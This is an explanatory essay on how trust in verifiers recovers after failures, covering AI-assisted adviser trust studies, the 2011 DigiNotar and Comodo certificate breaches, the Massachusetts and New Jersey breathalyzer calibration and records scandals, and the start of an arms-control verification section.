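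Adding a second checker may not protect the first one's reputation. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people evaluated an adviser who worked alone or with an AI assistant that intervened proactively or reactively. The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser and willingness to use the adviser again, and the AI's involvement did not significantly change that loss. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) also measured trust in the AI. Among 219 participants who saw an expert with AI support, the expert's failure lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed, and trust in the AI may have fallen by too little to detect. Still, doubt seems to spread less easily between a person and a machine than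 between two algorithms that people assume are the same.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when an AI auditor, rather than an AI system, turns out to have missed something. Their opinion of the institutions behind the audit would probably affect their response. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, found that people who distrust national institutions tend to extend that skepticism to AI systems. An auditor in a country where such distrust is common would start with less of the goodwill that led people in the earlier experiments to excuse a single failure.

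## The DigiNotar breach, whose extent nobody could establish

In most of those experiments, people predicted how they would react to a failure. In 2011, browser makers had to react to a real one, after an intruder obtained false certificates from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. They rejected everything DigiNotar had issued, including thousands of certificates that were almost certainly genuine. Earlier that year, they had kept accepting certificates from another company, Comodo, after an intruder who left the same signature obtained false ones there. The most important difference was that DigiNotar, unlike Comodo, could not list its false certificates.

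### What a certificate authority vouches for

A browser that opens google.com must check that the computer at the other end belongs to Google. The site supplies a certificate, a small file that ties its name to a public key, which the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. A certificate authority digitally signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. A false certificate is a miss because it presents an impostor as genuine.

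In 2011, browsers generally let any certificate authority they trusted vouch for any website. DigiNotar, which began in 1998 as a collaboration among Dutch notaries, could sign a certificate for google.com that most browsers would accept just as they would one Google had ordered itself. Google could not protect its users by choosing a careful authority, because an attacker could still get a certificate through another authority with weaker safeguards.

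To exploit a false certificate, an attacker also has to redirect the victims' traffic. The attacker can then pose as the real site and read whatever the victims send, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. The main defense is revocation, in which the authority cancels the certificate. To check for revocation, many browsers send the certificate's serial number to the authority's server. In line with the technical standard, DigiNotar's server answered "good" for any number the company had not revoked, even one that appeared nowhere in its records.

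### From break-in to bankruptcy

Most of what we know about the breach comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on August 30, 2011, and later worked for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), dates the first entry to June 17. The intruder broke into two public web servers that ran outdated software, moved through the office network, and on July 1 reached the servers that issued certificates. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunneled through other machines.

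The intruder first succeeded in creating a false certificate on July 10 and had made 283 by the end of that day. Two more batches of 124 each, on July 18 and 20, brought the known total to 531. The certificates covered Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA, among others.

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test was out of order. When it began working again on July 19, it showed that the certificates and records did not match. According to the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), staff found and revoked 128 certificates immediately, another 129 by July 21, and 75 more on July 27. An outside security firm reported that the intruder had controlled two of the issuing servers. DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident and did not tell the browser makers.

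The 332 revoked certificates did not include the most damaging one, which was valid for every address ending in google.com. On August 4, its use against people in Iran rose sharply. By August 29, DigiNotar's server had answered "good" to 654,313 queries about it, from 298,140 IP addresses. The final report's summary places 95 percent of those addresses in Iran, but its detailed figures give 95 percent as the share of queries. Many of the other addresses belonged to relays that people use to hide their location. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an address and some older browsers sent no queries. Whoever ran the attack could probably read victims' Gmail messages and capture their passwords.

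A Gmail user in Iran, rather than DigiNotar's own checks, exposed the attack by posting a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a support forum on August 28. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. That week, Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its Firefox browser's list of trusted certificate issuers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on September 3, and most of the remaining browser makers followed. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on September 19, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day.

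### Why nobody could clear a certificate

DigiNotar could not cancel only the false certificates, because it had neither a complete list of them nor a reliable way to recognize the genuine ones.

The company's logs could not provide a complete list of the certificates the intruder had issued. The intruder had compromised all eight issuing servers, and the software that logged new certificates ran on the same machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that someone had deleted or altered records there. The serial number of the Google certificate, for example, survived only in a deleted database that Fox-IT managed to recover. A clean log was therefore no evidence that a server had been safe, although a suspicious entry was still some evidence of misuse. Most of the log files passed an integrity check, but they would also have passed if the intruder had backed them up, issued certificates and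 then restored the backup.

Fox-IT also compared the serial numbers in the servers' databases with the certificates it could find, and 236 had no match. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but at least one belonged to a certificate that had been issued, the Google one. Thirty-three of the unexplained numbers were on three servers whose logs showed no false certificates. Investigators also had no serial number for 198 of the false certificates in the logs, and nobody can revoke a certificate individually without one. The figure of 531 is therefore a minimum, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues considered the true total unverifiable.

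Fox-IT had no complete list of false certificates, so it tried relying on a list of genuine ones. From September 1, DigiNotar's server returned "revoked" for any serial number not in the company's office records. This helped, but some browsers never queried the server, and an attacker who controls a victim's connection may be able to block its response. DigiNotar's software might also have let the intruder copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates, changing only the public key and its identifier. The server would have returned "good" for such a copy.

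The possibility of copies cast doubt even on certificates issued years before the break-in. Unlike the motorist in the earlier example, who doubted old inspections because the inspectors now seemed less competent, a browser maker could be sure that DigiNotar had worked flawlessly until June and still be unable to tell its old certificates from forgeries. Comparing certificates with a complete set of the genuine ones, including their public keys, would have exposed any copy if that set had been stored beyond the intruder's reach. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, makes such a comparison possible.

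Fox-IT did clear one group of certificates, which an authority called CCV issued to protect electronic payments in shops. Every authority that DigiNotar ran signed certificates with a secret key in a separate hardware module, and someone had to activate the key with a smartcard. The intruder controlled CCV's server and had installed a password-cracking tool on it. But DigiNotar said that CCV's smartcard had been in a vault the whole time, and without the card the intruder could not have issued anything in CCV's name.

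Similar evidence might have cleared other authorities. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that an offline record of when each smartcard was in use could have shown that some keys were inactive during the intrusion. Such a record, even on paper, might have saved part of the business, but DigiNotar had none. The hardware module kept its own logs but lost them whenever someone switched it off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to store them on a separate server. Even the CCV exception depends on DigiNotar's own statement about the vault.

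### Mozilla's reasons and the Dutch government's reversal

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (September 2, 2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar. DigiNotar had found false certificates six weeks earlier, some of them for Mozilla's own add-ons site, but had not notified Mozilla. The scope of the breach was unknown because the intruder had issued certificates "without proper logging". People had also reported seeing the certificates in real attacks.

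Some readers objected that this punished innocent customers. One suggested blocking only the certificates issued after the break-in. Firefox already let users override the warning only for certificates dated before July 1. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied to another reader that an unknown number of false certificates were in circulation and that "not enough is known to block just those certificates". He thought the dates on them were probably reliable, but noted that the first investigation had missed a whole batch and the second might have too.

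By then several attempts to limit the damage had failed. DigiNotar thought in July that it had found every false certificate, and the outside firm found only two of the eight compromised servers. In late August the Dutch government tried to protect the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services under a separate program called PKIoverheid, whose chain of signatures led back to the Dutch state. The government's computer emergency team said that DigiNotar issued these independently of its other certificates and that the breach had not affected them. Mozilla exempted them from the removal at the government's request.

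The exemption lasted only a few days. On September 2, the cabinet received unmistakable signals that the intruder might have compromised the government certificates too, according to a letter from two ministers to the lower house of parliament, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011). Prins found no proof that anyone had forged one, and the log files on their server passed the integrity check. But the intruder had gained full administrative access to that server, and nobody could explain two of its serial numbers. According to the final report, logging there had also stopped for about eight hours on July 2.

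At question time on September 6, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, said that there might be 2 percent uncertainty, and that this had been enough for the government to treat the certificates as entirely unreliable (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, 2011). The 2 percent was probably not a measured figure. But if a certificate did have a 2 percent chance of being false, rejecting it would make sense whenever accepting a false certificate did more than 49 times as much harm as accepting a genuine one did good, which is plausible for a tax return or a land registration.

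Rejecting the certificates also caused disruption. Papers of the Tweede Kamer record that the bar association went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper. Some organizations delayed the Microsoft update that would have made their computers reject DigiNotar's certificates, so that they had time to find another supplier. Even in November, when most of DigiNotar's remaining public certificates were canceled, the tax administration kept using some of its DigiNotar certificates, which browsers had rejected. It had added other security measures and accepted the small remaining risk.

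### The audits DigiNotar had passed

DigiNotar had a valid audit certificate throughout the intrusion. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) issued it on November 1, 2010, and it was due to run for three years with annual checks. The firm confirmed that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met two European standards. ETSI TS 101 456 covered qualified certificates, which people use to make electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. ETSI TS 102 042 covered several other types, including the "extended validation" certificates that websites buy as stronger proof of identity.

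Mozilla, too, relied on this audit. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether DigiNotar had a current audit at the time of the attack, and Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla pointed to this certificate. Schultze also quoted an older audit report that had found "effective controls" over the integrity of DigiNotar's keys. When he asked whether Mozilla would still accept audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers, Wilson replied "TBD".

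Fox-IT's findings were hard to reconcile with a clean audit. Prins reported that all the issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one username and one weak password gave access to all of them. The public web servers lacked security updates. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and DigiNotar had no secure central logging.

Another participant in the mailing-list discussion, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested that the audit criteria might allow such weaknesses, that DigiNotar might have hidden them, or that the auditor might have done a poor job. There is good evidence for the first possibility. In March 2012 the new interior minister sent parliament the results of several inquiries, in a letter printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012). The inquiries found that audits needed to look harder at the computer systems as well as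 at how a company managed them. The government had relied heavily on audit reports before the break-in, but these listed only departures from the standard, so regulators could not see what the auditors had tested.

Lax criteria may not explain everything, though. On September 14, 2011, the Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates, about 4,200 of which were in use. Frantzen (2011), in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*, reports that OPTA found several breaches of ETSI TS 101 456, one of the two standards that PricewaterhouseCoopers had said ten months earlier that DigiNotar met. Either DigiNotar's security had deteriorated since the audit, or the auditor had missed something. OPTA relied on Fox-IT's investigation, and the claimant who later challenged the decision in court did not dispute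 Fox-IT's expertise (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013).

### Why Comodo kept its status

On March 15, 2011, an intruder got into the account of a company that checked applicants on Comodo's behalf and used it to order nine false certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists all nine with their serial numbers. Comodo canceled the certificates as soon as it discovered them and alerted the main browser makers.

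A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a Persian phrase that also appeared after the Comodo breach. This suggests that the same person was involved, although a phrase is easy to copy.

| | Comodo | DigiNotar |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder controlled | One partner's ordering account | All eight issuing servers |
| Known false certificates | 9, all with serial numbers | At least 531, of which 198 had no known serial number |
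| When Mozilla learned of the breach | About a day after it happened, from Comodo | Nearly six weeks after DigiNotar detected it, from Google |
| Known attacks on the public | None | One, affecting about 300,000 IP addresses |
| Mozilla's response | Blocked the nine certificates | Rejected all DigiNotar certificates |

Mozilla needed only to add the nine serial numbers to a blacklist inside Firefox, and it released the update on March 22. Outsiders had to take Comodo's word that the list was complete. But it was at least more credible than any list DigiNotar could have produced, because the intruder had used an ordering account and, according to Comodo, had never reached the systems that kept the records.

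Comodo also had a chance to show that it had fixed the problem. It reported that on March 26 it stopped an attempt to order a certificate through a reseller's account, and said the controls it had added after the first breach removed any risk of a false certificate.

### Disclosure, a complete list or market size

The two companies differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot alone show which difference kept Comodo from being removed. Mozilla listed DigiNotar's silence first among its reasons, and said the silence raised doubts about whether Mozilla could protect users from future breaches. This fits the experiment in which people lost far more trust after a closed failure than an open one. Penalizing silence also gives other authorities a reason to report their mistakes. As one reader commented on Mozilla's post, removing Comodo despite its candor would have taught authorities never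 to publicize an error.

But even with prompt disclosure, nobody could have identified all of DigiNotar's false certificates. If the company had notified Mozilla on July 19, Firefox could have blocked the 128 certificates that DigiNotar knew about, but not the Google certificate used in August. Mozilla might have removed DigiNotar before the attack in Iran began. That would have protected many people, but it would not have saved the company.

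The attack does not explain the scale of the response either. Once DigiNotar had revoked the Google certificate, browser makers could have blocked just that certificate, as they had blocked Comodo's nine. They rejected DigiNotar's other certificates as well because fraudulent ones that nobody had identified might still be used in attacks.

The best evidence for the importance of a complete list comes from the Dutch government certificates. DigiNotar had issued these too and had kept silent about the breach, but Mozilla went on accepting them while it had an assurance that the breach had not reached them. Mozilla rejected them a few days later, when the government withdrew that assurance. DigiNotar's size and record of disclosure were the same as before, but there was no longer a belief that someone could separate the safe certificates from the others. This evidence is strong but not conclusive,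 because Mozilla may also have been deferring to a government's request.

Market size probably mattered too. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) says that advising users to stop trusting Comodo risked breaking "a significant portion of the legitimate web". Mozilla gave this as a reason for delaying a public warning, which it later called the wrong decision. One reader complained that Comodo seemed "too big to fail". Veditz argued that the DigiNotar breach endangered many times more people than the removal would harm. That argument would have been harder to make about a larger company.

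Comodo had issued the nine certificates directly from one of its root certificates, which sit at the top of the chain of signatures. Mozilla therefore had few options between blocking the certificates one by one and rejecting everything under that root. Mozilla asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate certificate for each partner, so that browsers could block one partner without affecting the others.

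These two cases cannot show what browser makers would have done if a company of Comodo's size had been unable to list its false certificates. A later Dutch case shows that good records can help an issuer. Late in 2011 the Dutch government faced questions about certificates from KPN, a telecommunications company. According to Tweede Kamer papers, investigators checked every government service certificate that KPN had issued since March 1 and found adequate records for all of them, so the government concluded that none was false. But the investigators could check only the certificates they knew about, and DigiNotar had not known that it issued the certificate that did it the most damage.

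## Breathalyzers, secret code and withheld records

A court that stops accepting breath tests must also decide what to do about people it has already convicted, whereas browser makers could reject DigiNotar's certificates and leave its customers to buy new ones. In Massachusetts, drunk-driving defendants spent years challenging the secret software in the state's breath-testing machines, and judges concluded that the software worked. The courts still excluded nearly eight years of results, because the state laboratory had calibrated machines without written procedures and then hidden records of failed calibrations.

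### From a breath to a number

Massachusetts police began using Draeger's Alcotest 9510 breathalyzer in 2011. The 2017 Massachusetts District Court ruling *Commonwealth v. Ananias* explains how it works. The driver blows into a tube, and the breath enters a chamber lit by infrared light. Alcohol absorbs light at a wavelength of 9.5 microns, so less light reaches the detector when the breath contains more alcohol. Part of the breath also goes into a fuel cell, where the alcohol reacts and produces an electric current proportional to the amount present.

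Software then converts the infrared reading into an estimate of the driver's blood alcohol, on the assumption that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of air from deep in the lungs. A reading of 381 micrograms per liter of breath becomes 0.08 grams per 100 milliliters of blood, or 0.08 percent, the legal limit. A defense expert argued for a multiple of 1,800, which would reduce that result to 0.069, but the judge found that most specialists accept 2,100.

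The fuel cell checks the other sensor's reading. If the two disagree by more than 38 micrograms per liter, or about 0.008 percent on the blood-alcohol scale, the breath may contain a substance other than alcohol, and the machine should report an error instead of a result.

To calibrate a breathalyzer, a technician gives it a gas or vapor with a known alcohol content and checks that the reading matches. In New Jersey, technicians use the vapor from an alcohol solution heated to 34 degrees Celsius, about the temperature of breath. An expert testified in *State v. Eileen Cassidy* that an error of one degree would shift later readings by 7 percent (Timpone, 2018), which is enough to turn a true 0.075 percent into 0.080.

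Nobody can retest a driver's breath later. The machine stores the readings from both sensors, but if a technician calibrated it badly, the stored numbers may be wrong too. A court therefore has to rely on the laboratory's records of how it prepared the machine.

### Arguments over the source code

Kirk Camblin, whom Massachusetts police arrested in 2008, asked to see the source code (the text programmers write to control a machine) for the Alcotest 7110, an older breathalyzer model that had measured his blood alcohol at 0.16 percent. He and 61 other defendants then asked the court to exclude their results. *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (Botsford, 2015), an opinion of the state's Supreme Judicial Court (SJC), describes the dispute.

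The defendants' basic argument was that a breath test plays a large part in a drunk-driving prosecution, so in fairness a defendant should have the chance to challenge how the machine arrives at its number. Official approval did not meet that need, because Massachusetts accepted only machines on a list kept by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which does not examine source code.

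The defendants also had reason to think calibration might not expose a software error. According to a report they submitted, the code followed different instructions when measuring a calibration sample than when measuring a person's breath. The state did not rebut this claim. If the report was right, a machine could pass every calibration and still misread drivers' breath, much as the rigged gas pumps in Los Angeles were accurate at the amounts inspectors drew.

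One defense expert ran a standard code-checking program, which flagged more than 7,000 errors. The state's analyst replied that such programs raise many false alarms and that any code of this length contains mistakes. He agreed that one common type of error was an unsafe practice, but said it did not occur in the code that measures alcohol. The defense expert could not identify an error that would definitely produce a wrong result.

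Draeger treated the code as a trade secret but eventually let two defense experts examine it under a nondisclosure agreement. This arrangement answers most of the commercial objection because competitors never see the code, though the public still has to trust the experts who examine it.

Another objection to disclosure is that nobody needs the code if the machine gives the right answers. Black-box testing checks the answers by running the machine on known samples. Edward Conde, a chemical engineer who tests breathalyzers at a federal research center, has examined about 800 and says most fail at first. The 9510 passed all eight of his tests, which included accuracy, acetone interference, temperature and vibration. But Conde tested a generic machine without the Massachusetts software, and a tester can try only the conditions he thinks of. Someone reading the code can look for rarer failures,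 but can't see whether Draeger set up a particular machine correctly.

Reviewing the code was also slow and expensive. By the time of the *Ananias* ruling, the court had approved more than $350,000 in public money for the defense, and the prosecution had paid one of its experts $125,000. Thousands of other cases were waiting for the result.

### Reliable code, unreliable calibration

A judge had rejected the joint challenge by Camblin and the other defendants without holding a hearing, mainly because state law made breath tests admissible. In 2015 the SJC ruled that a statute could not shield a new scientific method from challenge, and it sent the case back for a hearing on reliability. *Breath Test Litigation Update* (Silvia, 2023), an account by one of the lead prosecutors in the later litigation, reports that a lower court then found the 7110 reliable and that the SJC upheld that finding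 in 2017.

By then the police had replaced the 7110 with the 9510, and about 600 defendants were challenging the new machine together in *Ananias*. Judge Robert Brennan heard ten days of testimony in January 2017. Several apparent flaws in the code turned out to be harmless. For example, the code seemed to switch the fuel cell off, but a separate file for Massachusetts switched it back on. Some steps did not check whether the previous step had worked, but another program running in the background stopped the machine if an error occurred. The defense had won the right to test two machines itself and had hired an expert to do so, but it never called that expert as a witness.

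The defense found a more serious problem in the test records. In 15 of the 93,000 results in a state database, the machine had reported a number even though its sensors disagreed by more than the permitted amount. Draeger and the state laboratory investigated only after the defense raised the issue. Draeger's staff had entered the wrong limit, and the first two machines that investigators checked allowed a difference of 60 micrograms per liter instead of 38. By the time a Draeger manager testified, investigators had inspected 90 machines and found none with the correct setting, although some were too strict. Reading the source code would probably not have exposed this, because the settings varied from machine to machine. Brennan called this "mystifying and disturbing", but ruled that it did not undermine the science, since the limit affects only whether the machine reports a result.

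He was less satisfied with the Office of Alcohol Testing, the unit of the state police crime laboratory that certified every machine once a year. Its four scientists, including the supervisor, Melissa O'Meara, had no written procedure for calibrating the 9510 until September 2014. They filled in checkbox worksheets that omitted important details such as the permitted range of the sensor readings. O'Meara testified that scientists learned these details by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan concluded that nobody could assume a given scientist had understood or applied the right standards.

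His ruling of February 16, 2017, therefore separated the results by date. Courts could accept tests from machines that the office had certified after it adopted a written procedure in September 2014. They would exclude earlier tests unless prosecutors could show that the office had calibrated the machine properly. This limited the loss of trust fairly well, since it cast doubt only on results from the period with the known fault and let prosecutors use those they could show were sound.

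### The worksheets that the laboratory held back

The arrangement lasted less than six months. To defend earlier results, prosecutors began calling the office's scientists to testify at hearings. One hearing, on August 2, 2017, revealed that the office had not disclosed records of a machine failing certification tests. At about the same time, defense lawyers obtained far more of these records through a freedom-of-information request than the office had given the court. Case-by-case review depended on the office's witnesses and files, and nobody could any longer assume that the files were complete.

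Brennan had ordered the office to hand over all its certification worksheets. *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (Gaziano, 2023), a later SJC opinion, reports that the office produced 1,976 worksheets, only 11 of which recorded a failed calibration, and deliberately withheld another 432 that did. The failure rate was about 0.6 percent in the disclosed worksheets and about 18 percent once the withheld ones were included.

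O'Meara told state investigators that the failures were irrelevant, because every machine used to test a driver had eventually passed. But before September 2014, when a machine failed, the office let it rest and tested it again, sending it for repair only if it failed a second time. As Littlewood and Wright warned about reactor software, anyone who repeats a test often enough will eventually get a pass. A machine that passed on its second try may have been sound, but a defendant would have wanted to know that it had failed its first.

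The state's October 2017 report found that O'Meara had told scientists to remove failed worksheets from the files they sent out. Prosecutors, unaware of this, had assured the court that the disclosure was complete. The withholding went back at least to June 2011. Boston 25 News reported that state officials fired O'Meara, and that the office had told local police about invalid tests as early as 2013 but did not tell prosecutors until two years later. Officials said they could not immediately tell how many cases the withheld records affected, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

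District attorneys stopped using breath tests while the two sides negotiated. In a settlement that Brennan approved, the state agreed not to defend the excluded results, except in cases of homicide, serious injury or a fifth or later offense. In January 2019 he extended the exclusion to later tests, including those he had accepted in 2017. He ruled that the defendants had not received a fair hearing on reliability, because they had argued the original case without hundreds of relevant records. He had not found a new fault in the machines.

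### How accreditation brought the tests back

Brennan set seven conditions for readmitting the tests. The laboratory had to apply to a national accreditation board, which checks laboratories against published standards, and show that its application was likely to succeed. The other six conditions, which concerned openness, required the office to publish the application and information about the board's requirements, adopt and publish a policy on disclosing evidence, train its staff to recognize evidence that might help a defendant, and publish the training materials.

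In 2017 Brennan ruled that a lack of accreditation did not in itself make the office's work unreliable, and O'Meara testified that only 22 calibration laboratories in the country were accredited. Two years later Brennan needed evidence from outside the laboratory, because its own assurances were no longer very credible. Massachusetts District Court's *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results* (2019) describes his aim as finding when the tests were reliable and "when the public would trust them as reliable".

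The board sent the office a report on its assessment on June 12, 2019, but neither prosecutors nor defendants received it until July 8. Brennan wrote that the delay inspired little confidence and that he was tempted to impose a further penalty. But he decided that the office's other efforts at openness made up for the delay, and he readmitted tests from any machine the office had calibrated and certified on or after April 18, 2019.

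The state wanted the cutoff to depend on the date of the driver's test. Brennan used the date of certification instead, so a driver who took a test that summer on a machine certified in March could still have the result excluded. This rule fits the problem better, since any doubt about a calibration applies to every test until the machine is calibrated again.

Accreditation did not prevent another suspension. *MA Breath Test Litigation, OAT, and Steps Forward* (Bernard, O'Sullivan and Rall, 2023) reports that a problem with recertifying the officers who give the tests led most district attorneys to stop using results in 2021. Brennan also suspended their use until January 2022. This suspension lasted about a year at most, compared with almost two years for the first. A settlement in 2022 created an ombudsman for disclosure and a working group of prosecutors and defense lawyers. It also provided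 for a video recording of a calibration, with both sides present.

Under the Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory's *Discovery Materials Policy for the Office of Alcohol Testing* (2025), anyone can register on a public website to see certification and repair records. When someone requests a machine's certification file, the laboratory must include incomplete attempts, a kind of record it used to remove. The machines also send their data to a separate criminal justice database, and the Office of Alcohol Testing must publish a notice if a machine's memory does not match the database. The police still use the same model, the Alcotest 9510, and the laboratory's *Breath Test Operator's Manual* (2026) requires new operators to complete a training test on one.

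### Convictions that relied on the tests

Excluding old results from future trials did not help people who had already pleaded guilty. Lindsay Hallinan had admitted to drunk driving in 2013 after a breath test put her blood alcohol at 0.23 percent and her lawyer told her the case was unwinnable. When she tried to withdraw the plea, Brennan ruled that she had not shown that the misconduct affected her case. She had never requested records from the office, so it had not withheld any from her.

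The SJC reversed that decision in 2023. It held that the misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants and that courts must presume egregious government misconduct in all of those defendants' cases. Gaziano reasoned that defendants should not bear the burden of proving a failure for which the government was entirely responsible. The court had created a similar presumption after a scandal at a state drug laboratory, where a chemist could not say which results she had fabricated. As with DigiNotar, nobody could separate the good results from the bad, so the relying party treated them all as suspect.

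But the court refused to dismiss all the cases. A drug conviction usually depends on a laboratory result showing that the substance was illegal, while prosecutors can prove drunk driving without a breath test, using an officer's observations, roadside tests or the driver's own statements. Defendants must therefore each show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known of the misconduct. Hallinan met this test because the other evidence against her was weak. The troopers had dealt with her only briefly, and her lawyer said that juries tended to acquit in similar cases without a breath result.

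The remedy combines a blanket rule about the laboratory with individual review of each conviction. Blanket exclusion is quick and doesn't require defendants to obtain records from an office that hid them, but it discards many results that were probably accurate. Individual review preserves convictions with other good evidence, but it could require thousands of hearings.

The presumption has not guaranteed that defendants can withdraw their pleas. In *Commonwealth vs. D.H* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld a refusal to vacate a guilty plea from 2017. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2025) describes another case in which an appeals panel required a hearing before a defendant could withdraw his plea. The panel rejected his argument that the plea was plainly invalid because the trooper who tested him had been caught up in an unrelated scandal over fraudulent overtime claims.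 As a result, only the misconduct at the laboratory automatically counted in his favor.

The exclusion may still be too narrow. Silvia notes that the *Hallinan* decision does not address tests from the older Alcotest 7110, and doubts that the office's dysfunction began only in 2011.

### New Jersey's skipped thermometer

New Jersey's supreme court examined the Alcotest 7110 and its source code in *State v. Chun* (2008). It accepted the machine, provided the state recalibrated each unit every six months. In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police sergeant, with falsely certifying that he had followed the full calibration procedure. The state alleged that he had skipped a thermometer check on three machines, but 20,667 people had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated.

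The state argued that the skipped thermometer check was redundant because two other temperature probes would have caught an error. But Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, and the thermometer was the only temperature check independent of the company. If Draeger's laboratory had used the wrong temperature, the heating units and both probes could all have been wrong together, a common-cause failure. Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure, testified that he had included the thermometer to guard against this.

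The state also claimed that ten things would have to go wrong at once to produce a bad result. A retired judge appointed by the court to hear the evidence found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. He did not find that any driver's result was wrong. In 2018 the supreme court adopted his findings and excluded tests from machines calibrated without the thermometer, because nobody knew how much error this had introduced. It also recommended that technicians write down each thermometer reading. If Dennis's procedure had required this, there would have been a record to check.

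The state still had to identify the affected drivers. Thomas Zingis faced a heavier sentence in 2018 because of an earlier conviction, and prosecutors argued that the earlier test must have been sound because he had never received a notice about Dennis. *State v. Thomas Zingis* (Noriega, 2024) describes an inquiry that found the state had neither identified nor notified everyone affected, so the lack of a notice was weak evidence that his test was sound.

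But the state had kept data on 236,664 tests from 2008 to 2016, including the serial number of each machine and the date of its last calibration. Comparing a driver's entry with the files on Dennis's calibrations shows whether the test is suspect. The inquiry did this for Zingis's 2012 test and found that Dennis had not calibrated the machine. In 2024 the court ordered the state to publish the data with names removed and to make this comparison whenever it seeks a heavier sentence based on a conviction from those years.

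Tests from properly calibrated machines remained usable. A New Jersey appeals court upheld a conviction based on a 2019 Alcotest reading, although the defendant had demanded the thermometer records.

### Code, calibration or concealment

| Problem | Results that courts excluded | Could prosecutors rescue individual results? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the Alcotest code | None | Not needed |
| Unwritten calibration methods in Massachusetts | Machines certified from June 2011 to September 2014 | Yes, with proof that the office had calibrated the machine properly |
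| Withheld records in Massachusetts | Exclusion extended to April 2019 | Only in the most serious cases, under the settlement |
| Skipped thermometer in New Jersey | Tests that relied on Dennis's calibrations | No |

The secret code did the least damage. Minnesota had a similar fight over a different machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, and in 2012 its supreme court also upheld the results, except for some tests in which the machine had reported an inadequate breath sample. In Massachusetts the code passed, but demanding it got defendants a hearing, which led to the order for calibration records that the office disobeyed.

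In New Jersey, poor calibration was enough to exclude results. Dennis was accused of lying about his work, but the court asked only whether the tests were scientifically reliable without the thermometer. In Massachusetts, calibration accounted for a little over three years of excluded results, and the withheld records added more than four and a half. A prosecutor in *Commonwealth v. Daigle* told the judge that the state was holding back breath tests because of the litigation over disclosure, not because they were inaccurate. This resembles the experiments in which people lost much more trust after a concealed miss than after an admitted one.

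Concealment and calibration are hard to separate completely because the records the Massachusetts office hid were about calibration. If the office had disclosed them before the 2017 hearing, Brennan might have excluded some of the later results anyway. But he could have considered the evidence before deciding, and prosecutors might still have been able to defend individual machines.

The two states also lost very different shares of their tests. New Jersey could trace the fault to one sergeant, whose calibrations affected roughly a tenth of the tests in the state's data. In Massachusetts, one office certified every machine and decided which records the courts would see, so once it had misled the courts, they had no other verifier's results to rely on.

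## Arms control, where the failure itself is disputed

States that disagree about an arms control treaty rarely have a judge who can order records produced and decide what they prove, as the judge in Massachusetts could with the breath-testing laboratory. Disputes over whether verification failed can last for decades because the states are often rivals, keep much of their evidence secret, and each decide for themselves whether the other has cheated. Governments have kept one regime after a serious failure and ignored the findings of another that turned out to be right.

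### Who judges compliance

When a treaty has only two parties, each judges whether the other is complying with it. They usually meet in a private commission where they can discuss classified information, and Ifft thinks these commissions have generally been effective. In principle, each member of a larger treaty also makes its own judgment, but few are equipped to do so. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, could assess technical claims about Iran. Smaller states tend to rely on the treaty's governing body, which can sometimes refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

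A veto can also shut down the verifier. In October 2017, investigators for the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the finding and the next month vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

Secrecy makes agreement harder still, because revealing evidence may also reveal how a government got it. Ifft proposes that governments tell inspectors where to look without saying why. Inspectors would have less reason to believe an unexplained tip, but over time they would learn whose tips were reliable.

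### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia, and of using them itself in Afghanistan. This would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans toxin weapons. But as Tucker and Zilinskas note in *Assessing U.S. Proposals to Strengthen the Biological Weapons*, the convention has had no formal measures to monitor compliance since it took effect in 1975. So the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, had to act as investigator.

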